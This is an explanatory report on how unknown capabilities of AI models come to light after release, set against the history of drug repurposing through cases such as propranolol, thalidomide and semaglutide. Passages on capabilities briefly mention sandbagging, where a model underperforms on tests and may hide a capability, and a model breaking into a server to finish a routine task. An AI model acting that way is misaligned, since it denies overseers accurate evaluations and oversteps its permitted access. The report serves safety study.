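# How unintended AI capabilities are discovered after release, and what the history of drug repurposing suggests

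## What counts as a use or capability discovered after release

Drug repurposing means finding and establishing a new medical use for an existing drug. Some drugs gain several new uses. *Repurposing existing drugs for new uses* (Sahragardjoonegani, Beall and colleagues, 2021) reports that adalimumab (Humira), an anti-inflammatory drug, went on sale in the United States in 2002 with one approved use and had ten by 2021, while Botox went from two to nine. The paper also cites earlier research on stomach-acid drugs and antidepressants, in which about three quarters of all use was eventually for something other than the first approved purpose. Doctors, patients or a company's own scientists may find a new use, and sometimes they find a harm.

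General-purpose AI models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also reach the public before their makers know everything the models can do. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives a harmless example. After the release of a model that links images and text, users found that they could markedly improve its pictures by adding "generated by Unreal Engine", a reference to a video-game graphics program, to their requests. An ability to write malicious software or to guide someone through making a weapon could also go unnoticed until after release, and the length of the delay would then matter a great deal. Medicine has decades of records on how unexpected uses of drugs are discovered. These records can be a guide to AI only if the same kind of event is counted in both fields.

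### Trials, labels and off-label use

Before selling a new drug, a company tests it in people through clinical trials of growing size. The last stage before approval, phase 3, enrols roughly 300 to 3,000 participants, according to *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations*, a textbook from the professional society RAPS. The company designs these trials around the use it has in mind. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows wide latitude if the design meets federal standards, protects participants and reflects what the company knows about the product. Trials of this size and design can miss both harms and benefits. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74 percent chance that none of 3,000 participants taking it would be harmed. An unexpected benefit can go unnoticed because the investigators never thought to measure it.

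Regulators approve a drug for particular uses. FDA's guide for patients, *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*, explains that a company must show its drug to be safe and effective for the intended uses, and that "safe" means only that the benefits of a given use outweigh its risks. The drug's label, a document for clinicians, lists the conditions it is approved to treat, called indications, along with dosing and known risks. A doctor prescribes off-label when they give a chemotherapy for a cancer that is not on its label, give a drug in liquid form when FDA approved it as a capsule, or double the approved daily dose.

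Off-label prescribing is a normal part of medicine. The FDA regulates drugs but has traditionally left the practice of medicine to doctors, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs*. More than half of cancer drug use is off-label.

A drug's list of indications is therefore a poor record of what people have learned about it. Sahragardjoonegani and colleagues followed 197 drugs that the FDA approved from 1997 onward and that later faced competition from generics, the cheaper copies that other companies sell. Only 64 gained a new indication after approval. The others may have had no other uses, or their makers may have had too little to gain from paying for more trials. New indications almost stop once generics arrive, so money is probably a fair part of the reason, and a real use can stay off the label permanently.

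A new use counts as discovered when someone has noticed an effect and there is decent evidence that it is real, with or without a regulator's approval. Popularity is not a good measure, since doctors prescribed hydroxychloroquine widely for Covid-19 and that did not make it a treatment. According to an earlier study that Sahragardjoonegani and colleagues cite, 73 percent of off-label uses had little or no scientific support.

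An adverse event is any untoward medical occurrence in a patient who has received a drug. Under the international definition that FDA publishes, the drug need not have caused it, so even a broken leg can qualify. An adverse drug reaction is a narrower term for harms in which the drug is a plausible cause. The wider definition makes sense because a doctor with only one case seldom knows whether the drug caused the harm. But it covers only unfavourable signs. If a patient's unrelated illness clears up during treatment, that is not an adverse event, and there is no obvious form for reporting the improvement.

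### Release, capability and elicitation

An AI model's release corresponds to a drug going on sale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes a model from the system around it. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Developers release models in two ways. They keep a hosted model on computers they control and let users send it requests over the internet, so they can monitor the traffic and change or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, they publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does, for anyone to download. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and its users can remove its protections more easily and can run it where the developer can't monitor it.

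A general-purpose model has no list of indications like a drug's, because its developer offers it for an open-ended range of tasks. Without such a list to show whether a use is new, any definition of discovery has to start from what the developer knew about the model's capabilities.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Capabilities are hard to identify mainly because they depend on those conditions. A model may fail when asked a question plainly but succeed when asked to reason step by step, or when given fifty attempts or a calculator. Elicitation means using such methods, or light further training, to bring out what a model can do. Scaffolding is software around the model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts.

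One formal definition takes an average over conditions. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model M has a capability if

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\,[\,m(M; q, p)\,] \geq \tau$$

where q is a task from a family Q of similar tasks, p is one way of putting the request from a range P, m is a score for the result, and τ is a baseline. The average score has to stay clearly above the baseline, and small changes of wording must not upset it.

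Average success rate suits a benchmark but is a poor measure for questions of safety. A model might write working attack code nine times in ten when a user phrases the request in one peculiar way, and never under 99 other phrasings. Its average success rate over the 100 would be 0.9 percent. A tester who relied on that average would probably report that the capability was absent, but a user who knew the phrasing could reliably get working attack code. In this report, a capability is something a model can do under *some* realistic combination of prompt, tools and effort, whether or not it does so by default.

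A model must still succeed across a range of similar tasks before it counts as having a capability. A program that printed random characters would eventually print a working exploit, but this would not show skill at hacking. Similarly, a model that recites a solution from its training data has not shown that it can solve the problem. A single striking output is a signal, meaning evidence strong enough to justify investigation but short of proof.

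A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent harm, such as a filter on requests or training that teaches the model to refuse them. Safeguards limit what users can readily obtain, but the model may still have the capability. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that even after developers try to remove a capability, it may be hard to tell whether it is gone or merely hidden.

### What the maker knew on release day

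When somebody shows that a released model can do something alarming, the news may be of four quite different kinds.

| Position at release | Later event | Discovery of a latent capability? |
|---|---|---|
| The maker did not know of the ability | Someone brings it out | Yes |
| The maker suspected the ability but did not test for it | Someone tests for it and finds it | Yes |
| The maker knew of the ability and relied on a safeguard | Someone gets past the safeguard | No, the safeguard failed |
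| The model lacked the ability | New tools or training supply it | No, someone added it |

A latent capability is one that a released model has but nobody has yet brought out or recognised. To count as discovered after release, a capability must have been present in the released version, and the maker must not have already established that it was there. A capability was present if someone could have brought it out on release day with the prompts, tools and effort that were realistic then.

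This report groups capabilities the maker didn't know about with those it suspected but never tested, because in both cases the capability is available but nobody has confirmed it. A maker that suspects a capability can test for it directly, while one that has no idea needs to search more widely. Drug companies often suspect a second use. A company may think its drug would help treat another disease, decide that a trial would be unprofitable, and leave doctors to find out.

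*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an influential paper, groups together methods that this distinction separates. It describes an "unexpected capabilities problem", in which dangerous abilities arise unpredictably and escape detection, and treats this separately from the problem of safeguards that fail. As ways of unlocking new capabilities after deployment, it lists step-by-step prompting, fine-tuning (further training on chosen data) and external tools. Grouping these is sensible for a regulator who wants to know whether a model on the market could become more dangerous, but not for measuring how long a capability went unrecognised. Anyone could have typed "think step by step" on the day a model was released, but they could not have connected it to a tool that did not yet exist. If both counted, the apparent delay for old models would grow whenever somebody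 built a better tool.

### Hard cases

The famous case of sildenafil (Viagra) does not meet the definition, because its effect on erections appeared before approval, while the company was still testing it for another purpose. Thalidomide qualifies because a doctor discovered after its release that it relieved a complication of leprosy. This benefit counts as new even though doctors already knew that the drug caused severe birth defects.

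A jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards, normally shows only that the safeguards were weak. It leads to a discovery if the model does something its maker did not know it could do.

Some releases fall between the categories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how, in 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. If someone later shows that such a model does give a novice real help, that counts as a discovery, because the developers had only suspected the capability and nobody had established it. Getting a forbidden question past the model's filter does not count as a discovery.

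Under the release-day condition, a model connected to a tool has gained an ability if the tool appeared after the model's release, but the capability was latent if the tool was already in common use and nobody had thought to connect it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) says it is unclear how to tell a method that reveals an existing capability from scaffolding that supplies one. Further training raises the same difficulty. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes drawing the line at what the model could already produce within a finite budget.

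The maker of an open-weight model should expect others to retrain it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes judging such a model by what a well-resourced actor could get it to do through fine-tuning. OpenAI tried something close to this by training its open-weight model gpt-oss to perform harmful tasks and measuring how capable it became. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) acknowledges that this training may not have reached the model's maximum capability. An ability that someone else created with new data and heavy training is still an addition to the model, though the maker can be at fault for failing to foresee it.

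Developers keep revising hosted models after release, so each version needs its own release date. Otherwise, an ability introduced in last month's update would look like one that people had overlooked for a year.

### Capability, use, behaviour and harm

A capability is something a model can do, such as finding flaws in software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent, a model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, identified 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. A use is what people do with a capability. Finding flaws is a dual-use capability because a maintainer can use it to repair software and a criminal can use it to break in. Behaviour is what the model does in a given situation, whether or not anyone asked for it, such as breaking into a server to finish a routine task. Harm is the damage that results from a use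 or behaviour, such as the theft of records.

Capability and harm often occur separately. A model can have a dangerous capability for years without hurting anyone, and a familiar capability can do damage in the wrong setting. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of copywriting, which is helpful in a company's internal communications and harmful in a propaganda campaign. Nothing in the model distinguishes the two uses during development. Misalignment, a propensity to act against human intentions, concerns behaviour. So does sandbagging, in which a model performs below its capabilities on a test, though sandbagging can also hide a capability. Most of these distinctions also apply to drugs. Lowering blood pressure is an effect of the substance, treating hypertension is a use, and a resulting faint is a harm. Behaviour has no good equivalent, because a drug does not act differently when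 it is being tested.

Whether a discovery gets reported also depends on who wants it. A new use for an old drug is usually welcome, and the doctor who finds it has reason to publish. Nobody wants an adverse reaction, so the patient has reason to complain. But someone who crushes a slow-release opioid tablet to inject it wants the effect and hides the practice. A person who finds that a model will help with a cyberattack is in much the same position, while a user who stumbles on a better way to make pictures is closer to the doctor. Looking only at new treatments would therefore make dangerous AI capabilities seem easier to recognize than they probably are, so the comparison must also include drug harms and drug misuse.

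## New uses of approved drugs found by clinicians

Doctors have good opportunities to find new uses for drugs because they can prescribe them off-label and see how patients respond. For a long time, the evidence that doctors found new uses was mostly anecdotal. In 2006, Harold DeMonaco, Ayfer Ali and Eric von Hippel published an attempt to count the discoveries and identify who made them.

### The drugs approved in 1998

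DeMonaco, Ali and von Hippel started with the 29 new molecular entities (drugs with an active ingredient new to the US market) that the FDA approved in 1998. They identified new uses with Micromedex, a commercial drug reference, then searched patents and medical literature published from 1999 to 2003 for the first report of each use. They also surveyed the people who wrote those reports, asking whether the idea had been their own and how they had come to it. They used the articles and survey answers to class each new use as a field discovery, which came out of clinical practice independent of research at a drug company or university, or a central discovery, which involved company or university researchers.

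Practising clinicians made 82 of the 143 discoveries, or 57 percent. The working paper that preceded the published article gives 85 of 144, or 59 percent. It also reports that 22 of the 29 drugs, about three quarters, gained at least one new use within the five years. By comparison, only a third of the drugs that Sahragardjoonegani and colleagues followed ever gained a new indication.

Three drugs, thalidomide, sildenafil and the antidepressant citalopram, account for 75 of the 143 new uses, while the other 26 drugs gained fewer than three each on average. Without thalidomide, the clinicians' share falls to about half. Doctors in other countries had known thalidomide since the 1950s, and citalopram had been on sale in Europe for about nine years before its American approval. Doctors had therefore had far longer than five years to think about these two drugs. It seems safest to say that clinicians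 found roughly half of the new uses, perhaps somewhat more.

About 60 percent of the authors who answered the survey said they had reasoned from the drug's pharmacology, meaning its known effects in the body. A doctor who knows that sildenafil widens blood vessels, for example, might try it on patients whose fingers go white and numb in the cold because the vessels there close up. Only 11 percent named serendipity, although the best-known stories of drug discovery are about lucky accidents.

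The study has serious limits. It covers a single approval year, and one unusual drug shifted the main result. Only 32 percent of the authors replied, so the researchers had to classify most of the discoveries from the articles alone, and the figures on motives describe a minority who may not be typical. People asked years later how they had an idea may also remember more reasoning than there was. The researchers also left out uses that proved ineffective, so the 143 uses are all successes, and the study doesn't show how many ideas doctors tried and abandoned for each one that worked.

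### Why clinicians find what companies miss

Von Hippel, an economist at MIT, has spent much of his career studying innovation by users, people who develop something to use it rather than to sell it. Such innovation is common outside medicine. A BBVA OpenMind review of this research reports that firms that needed lathes and milling machines were the first to build them, and that users developed about 80 percent of the most important scientific instruments in one sample. A doctor is a user of drugs in this sense, and wants a treatment that works for the patient being treated.

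Von Hippel's theory emphasizes lead users, who face a need before most of the market does and would benefit greatly from a solution. In medicine, they are often doctors whose patients have no good approved treatment. Such patients include children and pregnant women, whom researchers have historically excluded from trials. *Market failure in the diffusion of clinician-developed innovations* (von Hippel, DeMonaco and de Jong, 2017) cites figures suggesting that off-label use makes up as much as 85 percent of prescriptions in fields such as chemotherapy and the treatment of children.

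The number and variety of patients matter too. Suppose one in 2,000 people who take a drug also has a second illness that the drug happens to relieve. A trial with 3,000 participants would include one or two such people, if its rules admitted them. A million patients in ordinary care would include about 500, and their doctors may well be treating both conditions. Doctors also start trying new uses early. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025) cites research in which off-label use reached up to 43 percent of a new drug's prescriptions within six months of approval.

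Another reason clinicians find new uses is that they know things that are hard to pass on to others. An anaesthetist knows which complaints keep patients awake after surgery and which remedies fail, and little of this is written down anywhere a drug company would look. The pharmacology of an approved drug is published, so the anaesthetist can read about the drug more easily than the company can learn the unsolved problems of every specialty.

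If doctors work from what they already know, they should mostly find uses close to the approved one. Kateel, Hegde and Holla (2025), in *Mapping the therapeutic versatility of WHO essential medicines*, checked 486 drugs from the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines against a clinical database. They found recorded off-label uses for 292 of them, or 60 percent, with as many as 31 for rituximab, a cancer drug. Uses in a different branch of medicine from the approved one were fairly rare. This fits the theory but does not prove it, because a drug that kills one bacterium will often kill another, whoever thinks of trying it, and the database does not record who first thought of each use.

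### Propofol, botulinum toxin and propranolol

Anaesthetists use the sedative propofol to put patients to sleep before surgery. They often control pain with morphine injected near the spinal cord, which can cause intense itching that the usual drugs do little to relieve. A 1992 paper reported that propofol stops this itching, and von Hippel and colleagues asked its first author how his team had discovered the effect. He said that a patient with itching, nausea and vomiting had happened to receive a dose of propofol too small to cause sleep, and had reported that the itching stopped at once. The doctors repeated the treatment on other patients, with the same result. Nobody had set out to test propofol for itching, but the anaesthetists were giving both drugs, knew the itching was a problem and could repeat the observation within days.

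The cosmetic use of botulinum toxin (Botox), a muscle-relaxing protein, began with a patient's remark. In the 1980s Jean Carruthers, an eye doctor in Vancouver, was injecting the toxin to stop eyelid spasms when a patient noticed that the injections also smoothed her frown. Carruthers and her husband Alastair, a dermatologist, studied the effect and published their results in 1992. They then worked with a drug company on the trials, and the FDA approved the toxin for frown lines in 2002. The patient made her remark before the FDA had approved the toxin for any use, but the evidence that the effect was real and useful came afterwards. Credit for the discovery is hard to assign, because the patient noticed the effect but it took a doctor married to a dermatologist to see that many other people would want it.

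Propranolol, a heart and blood-pressure drug, was about half a century old when doctors in Bordeaux found that it shrinks infantile haemangiomas, benign tumours of the blood vessels that appear in the first weeks of life. *Propranolol in Use for Treatment of Complex Infant Hemangiomas* (Fette, 2013) reports that they affect up to 10 to 12 percent of white infants. Most of the tumours grow for some months and then slowly disappear, but a few threaten a child's sight or breathing.

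*Propranolol for Severe Hemangiomas of Infancy* (Léauté-Labrèze et al., 2008), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, described 11 children treated with propranolol. The first had a haemangioma on the nose. Corticosteroids, then the standard treatment, had stopped it growing, but the child developed a thickening of the heart muscle that obstructed blood flow. The doctors prescribed propranolol for the heart, and the tumour almost immediately became paler and smaller, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2010). Christine Léauté-Labrèze, the dermatologist who led the work, told Le Quotidien du Médecin that the team stopped the steroids after the child had taken propranolol for two months, and the tumour did not grow back. The team then tried propranolol on other infants whose haemangiomas had resisted steroids.

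Propranolol's effect on haemangiomas was large and quick, and the disease was common, yet apparently nobody had recognised the effect in decades of use. One likely reason is that few babies take heart drugs. Another is that haemangiomas eventually shrink by themselves, so a doctor who saw one fade in a child on propranolol could have assumed it was fading naturally. In the Bordeaux case, however, the tumour changed within days, at an age when haemangiomas normally grow.

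News of the finding spread quickly. David Plager, an eye surgeon at Indiana University, told the American Academy of Ophthalmology that he could not recall another drug gaining acceptance so quickly. Stanford Children's Health describes a baby with a haemangioma around her windpipe and heart that was too extensive for surgery. One of her doctors remembered overhearing people at a conference discuss the French patients and decided to try the drug.

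Formal proof took longer. The University of Bordeaux patented the discovery and brought in Pierre Fabre Dermatologie to develop a liquid version for infants, which won European approval in 2014, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien. In the company's trial, published the next year, 88 percent of infants on propranolol had improved by the fifth week, against 5 percent on placebo, according to Medical Xpress (2015). About one in ten of the treated babies needed another course.

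Propranolol also shows that it can be hard to sort discoveries into field and central. Doctors made the observation while treating a sick child, which makes it a field discovery. But they worked at a university hospital and the university owned the patent, so anyone who classed the discovery by the affiliations on the paper would probably call it central. DeMonaco and his co-authors must have met many such cases, and for most of them they had no reply from the discoverer to help them decide.

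### Why many discoveries never spread

A doctor who finds a beneficial new use for a drug often has little reason to publish it. The doctor's own patients benefit as soon as they are prescribed the drug, while publishing takes unpaid time and benefits other doctors' patients. Economists call this kind of benefit an externality and expect people to invest too little in producing it. The drug's maker would gain from more sales, but the FDA does not allow companies to promote unapproved uses, and companies seldom think the trials needed for approval are worth the cost.

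Von Hippel and colleagues looked for this market failure by surveying doctors on Sermo, an online community that then had 270,000 American members. The survey ran for four weeks in May 2014, and 1,008 doctors started it. Of those, 382 said they had discovered at least one valuable off-label use that was new as far as they knew, and 309 of the 382 answered the remaining questions. Four fifths of the 309 worked in community practices, outside academic hospitals.

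The researchers asked about four ways of spreading a discovery: talks at local hospital conferences, regional meetings and national meetings, and journal articles. Of the 309 doctors, 78 percent had done none of these. Two thirds had told colleagues nearby, but this had no detectable effect on how widely others took up the use. Doctors did not try harder to spread discoveries they thought were more important, averaging 0.27 of these activities for minor discoveries, 0.24 for moderate ones and 0.33 for major ones. Academic doctors did more than the rest, but only for minor and moderate discoveries. Von Hippel and colleagues suspect that academics publish partly for their reputations, which may depend on how technically interesting a finding is rather than on how useful it is in the clinic.

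Effort appeared to make a difference. For discoveries that their finders considered major, one additional activity was associated with a chance about 20 percentage points higher that many or nearly all other clinicians were using the discovery. This is a correlation, and doctors may be more willing to give talks when their colleagues are already interested. Even so, about half of the discoveries considered major had not spread widely.

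The doctors judged for themselves whether their discoveries were new and valuable, and nobody checked. If the same proportion of all Sermo's members had made a discovery, the total would be about 100,000, which is hard to believe unless a great many were duplicates or mistakes. Doctors with a discovery to report were also more likely to answer a survey about discoveries. The finding that few of them publicised their discoveries is more believable, since people have little reason to understate their own efforts.

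Only about one in twenty of the 309 had published an article, which took them an average of 183 unpaid hours. A count based on published literature, such as the one for the drugs of 1998, will therefore miss most of what doctors in community practice believe they have found. University researchers have to publish to advance their careers, so the true share of field discoveries may well be higher than 57 percent.

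Von Hippel and colleagues propose prizes or subsidies for spreading useful discoveries, and a simple online form for reporting them. Of the doctors surveyed, 71 percent said they would use a form that took 30 minutes, while 32 percent said they would write for a dedicated journal if it took eight to twelve hours. A form would surely bring in more reports. But the reason doctors most often gave for not sharing a finding, chosen by 47 percent, was that they wanted more evidence first. This is a reasonable concern, and not obviously a market failure. Making reporting easier would bring in mistakes along with discoveries, and someone would have to tell them apart.

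### How good the evidence is

A single doctor often treats too few patients to show whether a drug works. *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing* points out that a prescriber may be unable to distinguish a real effect from a placebo effect or natural recovery. Suppose that half of all patients with some complaint recover within a month regardless of treatment, and that 1,000 doctors each try a useless drug on three of them. About 125 of the doctors will see all three patients recover. If only those doctors report their results, their colleagues will hear of 125 independent successes.

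Clinicians judge a drug's effect more reliably when it is large, quick and visible, and when the patient would not have improved otherwise. Propofol's relief of itching met these conditions, as did the early response to propranolol. But no doctor could tell by watching patients that a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a fifth over ten years. Doctors were wrong about hormone replacement therapy, which the FDA approved for symptoms of the menopause. They began to prescribe it to prevent heart disease as well because studies of patient records looked promising, but Kadiyala and colleagues recount that a randomised trial later found that it increased both heart disease and breast cancer.

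*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) provides the standard estimate of how much off-label prescribing has good evidence behind it. The study used a national survey of American doctors to match 160 common drugs with the diagnoses for which doctors prescribed them in 2001. About 150 million prescriptions, 21 percent of the total, were off-label, and 73 percent of those had little or no scientific support. Psychiatric drugs did worst, with strong support for only 4 percent of their off-label use, according to a summary by AHRQ, a US government health research agency.

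Newer studies do not suggest that the problem has gone away. Kateel and colleagues found that only 11 percent of the off-label uses they recorded for essential medicines had the highest grade of evidence, from well-conducted trials or overwhelming experience. This figure is not directly comparable with the one for 2001, because they counted each use once, however often doctors prescribed it, and defined good evidence differently. They also found that clinical guidelines recommended 64 percent of the uses. Expert committees often endorse a use before anyone has run a strong trial, which may be reasonable for a rare cancer with no alternative treatment. According to *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)*, reviewers in Chinese hospitals judged the evidence insufficient for anywhere from about 3 to 41 percent of off-label use. The figure varied with the hospital, the department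 and presumably the strictness of the reviewer.

Off-label prescribing appears to be riskier for patients when it lacks strong evidence. In *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, Eguale and colleagues (2016) followed 46,021 adults in Quebec through electronic health records that listed the reason for each prescription. After adjustment for differences between patients and drugs, adverse drug events were 54 percent more frequent with off-label use that lacked strong evidence than with on-label use. Off-label use with strong evidence showed no clear increase. The estimated increase was 10 percent, but the data were compatible with anything from a 12 percent decrease to a 38 percent increase. Doctors may turn to poorly supported uses for patients who are already harder to treat, which could explain part of the difference.

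A use can remain popular for decades without anyone settling whether it works. The FDA approved trazodone in 1981 for depression, but doctors now prescribe it mainly for insomnia. Kadiyala and colleagues estimate that Americans filled 24 million prescriptions for it in 2019, at least 85 percent of them off-label. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine advises against using it for insomnia, while two systematic reviews concluded that it works. Americans spent about $195 million on trazodone for insomnia that year, roughly ten times the typical cost of a trial for FDA approval. Manufacturers have little reason to run such a trial because trazodone is a cheap generic. Competitors would share any extra sales after a good result, and a bad result could destroy most of the market.

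## New uses found through patients and side effects

Patients were the first to notice the effect in two of the discoveries already described. One told her doctor that Botox injections had smoothed her frown, and another reported that propofol had stopped an itch. A patient experiences the drug's effects all day, knows what their body was like before, and can notice a change that a trial's designers did not plan to measure. But the observation can lead to a new use only if the patient mentions it to someone who takes it seriously and can arrange to test it on other people.

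### Amantadine and Parkinson's disease

The antiviral drug amantadine went on sale in the United States in 1966 to prevent influenza. In 1968 a 58-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease told Robert Schwab, a neurologist in Boston, that her symptoms had eased while she was taking it. Schwab and his colleagues reported in 1969 that her stiffness, tremor and slowness of movement had improved markedly and returned soon after she stopped the drug.

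The return of her symptoms made her account much easier to believe. Parkinson's symptoms vary from day to day and often improve on placebo, but a patient who improves when she starts a drug and worsens when she stops it has done a crude experiment. She also told a specialist with many other patients who might benefit. Schwab's team gave amantadine to 163 of them for several days, and two thirds improved, according to *L-DOPA-therapy in Parkinson's disease*, a memoir of research in the field. The FDA approved the drug for Parkinson's disease in 1973, as *Moving to a non-dopaminergic approach for the treatment of OFF fluctuations* recounts.

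Later evidence was less impressive. *Medical Management of Parkinson's Disease* describes the benefit as real but usually brief, and cites a 2001 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The reviewers found only six controlled trials, which were not enough to show that amantadine worked against the disease. Doctors now use it mainly for the involuntary movements that levodopa, the standard Parkinson's drug, can cause. The woman was probably right about her own symptoms, but it took much longer to learn how far other patients could expect the same benefit.

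### Sildenafil and minoxidil

Pfizer developed sildenafil for angina, chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart. In the early 1990s, healthy volunteers who took repeated doses reported erections, along with complaints such as muscle aches. Ian Osterloh, who led the clinical work, later recalled that the team thought little of this at first. They became more interested when laboratory research showed that erections depend on a chemical pathway in blood vessels that sildenafil affects. Pfizer then tested the drug in men with erectile dysfunction, and the FDA approved it for that use in 1998. Sildenafil later gained another use, against high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. *A Rational Approach to Drug Repositioning in β-thalassemia* (Prosdocimi, Zuccato and colleagues, 2022) lists this use among successful cases of repurposing.

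The volunteers were more likely than ordinary patients to report side effects, because trial staff ask about them. A man who noticed the same effect while taking a heart drug at home might not have mentioned it, either because he was embarrassed or because he welcomed it.

The Upjohn company made minoxidil as a blood-pressure drug. In trials in the early 1970s, patients who took it grew hair on their faces and bodies, which doctors recorded as a side effect. Dermatologists at the University of Colorado saw that this unwanted hair growth might be a treatment for other patients, and began testing the drug on the skin. The FDA approved minoxidil tablets for severe high blood pressure in 1979. The next year, a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* described a bald man whose hair had grown back while he was taking them. The FDA approved a minoxidil lotion for male baldness in 1988.

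Hair growth got into the minoxidil trial records because patients disliked it. A side effect they welcomed, such as better sleep, might not have been recorded. Like sildenafil, minoxidil is not strictly a case of discovery after release, because the hair growth appeared before the drug was on sale, but both drugs show how a reported side effect can become a use.

### Thalidomide after its withdrawal

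Thalidomide's German maker sold it from 1957 as a sedative, and pregnant women took it for nausea. The company withdrew it in November 1961, after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. In 1964 Jacob Sheskin, a doctor at a leprosy hospital in Jerusalem, was treating a man with erythema nodosum leprosum, a complication of leprosy that causes fever and painful lumps in the skin. The pain kept the man awake and other sedatives had failed, so Sheskin gave him leftover thalidomide. The man slept, and within days the lumps began to clear.

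Sheskin tried the drug on other patients with similar results, and controlled trials later confirmed the effect. The FDA approved thalidomide for this complication in 1998, which is why such an old drug was in the group that DeMonaco and his co-authors studied.

Thalidomide came to be used against multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, partly through the efforts of a patient's wife. In 1994 researchers in Judah Folkman's laboratory in Boston showed that the drug blocks the growth of new blood vessels, which tumours need. Three years later Beth Wolmer, whose husband Ira had myeloma that no longer responded to treatment, was telephoning scientists to look for untried treatments. Folkman suggested thalidomide, and she persuaded Bart Barlogie, a myeloma specialist at the University of Arkansas, to give it to her husband.

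Thalidomide did not save Ira Wolmer, who died in 1998, but another of Barlogie's patients improved dramatically. Barlogie's team then tested the drug in 84 people, most of whom had relapsed after intensive chemotherapy. In about a third of them, the abnormal protein that myeloma cells produce fell by at least a quarter. The team published these results in 1999. The results led to related drugs such as lenalidomide, as Sadeghi, Adeli and colleagues (2021) note in *Drug Repurposing for the Management of Depression*.

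Beth Wolmer found an idea that scientists already had, rather than noticing an effect herself, and pressed a doctor to try it. At the time, thalidomide's reputation gave companies and doctors good reason to avoid it. If she and Barlogie had judged the drug by her husband's case alone, they would have concluded that it did not work.

### GLP-1 drugs and alcohol

Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, is one of the GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite. The FDA approved it for diabetes in 2017 and for obesity in 2021. As prescriptions rose, more and more patients reported losing interest in alcohol, many of them online. *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*, a 2026 review, counts social media posts as one of four basic sources of information on the subject.

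Accounts differ on whether patients or scientists first noticed the effect of GLP-1 drugs on drinking. Singh and Das (2026), in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, write that unexpected reports from patients brought these drugs into alcohol research. But Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, point out that experiments had already shown that the drugs make animals drink less. The dates suggest that scientists were first, since a Danish team published a trial of exenatide, an older GLP-1 drug, in 2022, a year before the case reports that Singh and Das cite. Most patients had presumably never heard of the animal studies, though, so they seem to have found the effect independently.

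*Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit* (Gray, 2026) reports on a spring 2026 survey of 2,009 American adults, 242 of whom were drinkers when they started a GLP-1 drug. Of these 242, 44.2 percent said they drank less in the first three months, 52.6 percent noticed no change and 3.3 percent drank more. Only 9.7 percent of all respondents had heard that the drugs might reduce the urge to drink, so expectation probably doesn't explain most of the reports. A bigger problem is that the survey had no comparison group. People who start a weight-loss drug are often trying to lose weight in other ways too, such as drinking less beer.

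The best evidence comes from a trial in Copenhagen, reported in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*. Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 108 people with obesity who wanted help with their drinking to injections of semaglutide or placebo for 26 weeks. Both groups also had cognitive behavioural therapy. At the start, participants drank heavily (for a man, at least 60 grams of alcohol in a day) on about 17 days in 30. The share of heavy drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and 26.4 with placebo, or roughly 12 and 8 days a month. Adjusted for how much people drank at the start, the difference was 13.7 points, or about four days a month.

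The large improvement on placebo shows why patients' reports could not have settled the question. Someone who had eight fewer heavy drinking days a month would naturally have credited the injections, even if they contained only salt water. Some of that improvement may not have been real. The blood level of phosphatidylethanol, a substance the body forms from alcohol, fell with semaglutide but on average did not change with placebo. Participants on placebo may have understated their drinking or may have cut down before giving the first blood sample.

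Many participants could also have guessed which treatment they were getting, since 57 percent of those on semaglutide had nausea, compared with 7 percent on placebo. Five people dropped out of the placebo group because they had obtained a prescription for semaglutide. The blood test, however, supports a real effect without relying on what anyone remembered or believed.

Smaller trials have given mixed results. Hendershot and colleagues gave 48 people who were not seeking treatment either low-dose semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. In a laboratory session where participants could have their favourite drink, those on semaglutide drank less, though only 25 people provided complete data. In daily life, they had weaker cravings and drank less on drinking days, but they did not have fewer drinking days, and their average consumption over all days did not clearly fall.

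Joseph Schacht's team at the University of Colorado tested semaglutide tablets on 50 people for eight weeks. The main measure was how strongly participants craved alcohol after holding and smelling their favourite drink for three minutes. The tablets did no better than placebo on this measure, according to Psychiatric News' *Oral Semaglutide Shows Promise for Reducing Alcohol Consumption* (2026), but everyday cravings and drinks per drinking day fell more with semaglutide. Hendershot's similar results make these findings more believable, but a few differences will often appear by chance in a trial that measures many things.

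The exenatide trial failed more clearly. Only 58 of the 127 people enrolled finished, and the drug did not reduce heavy drinking days overall. It seemed to help participants with obesity, but the researchers found this only by exploring the data afterwards. They treated it as a hypothesis and enrolled only people with obesity in their semaglutide trial, which succeeded.

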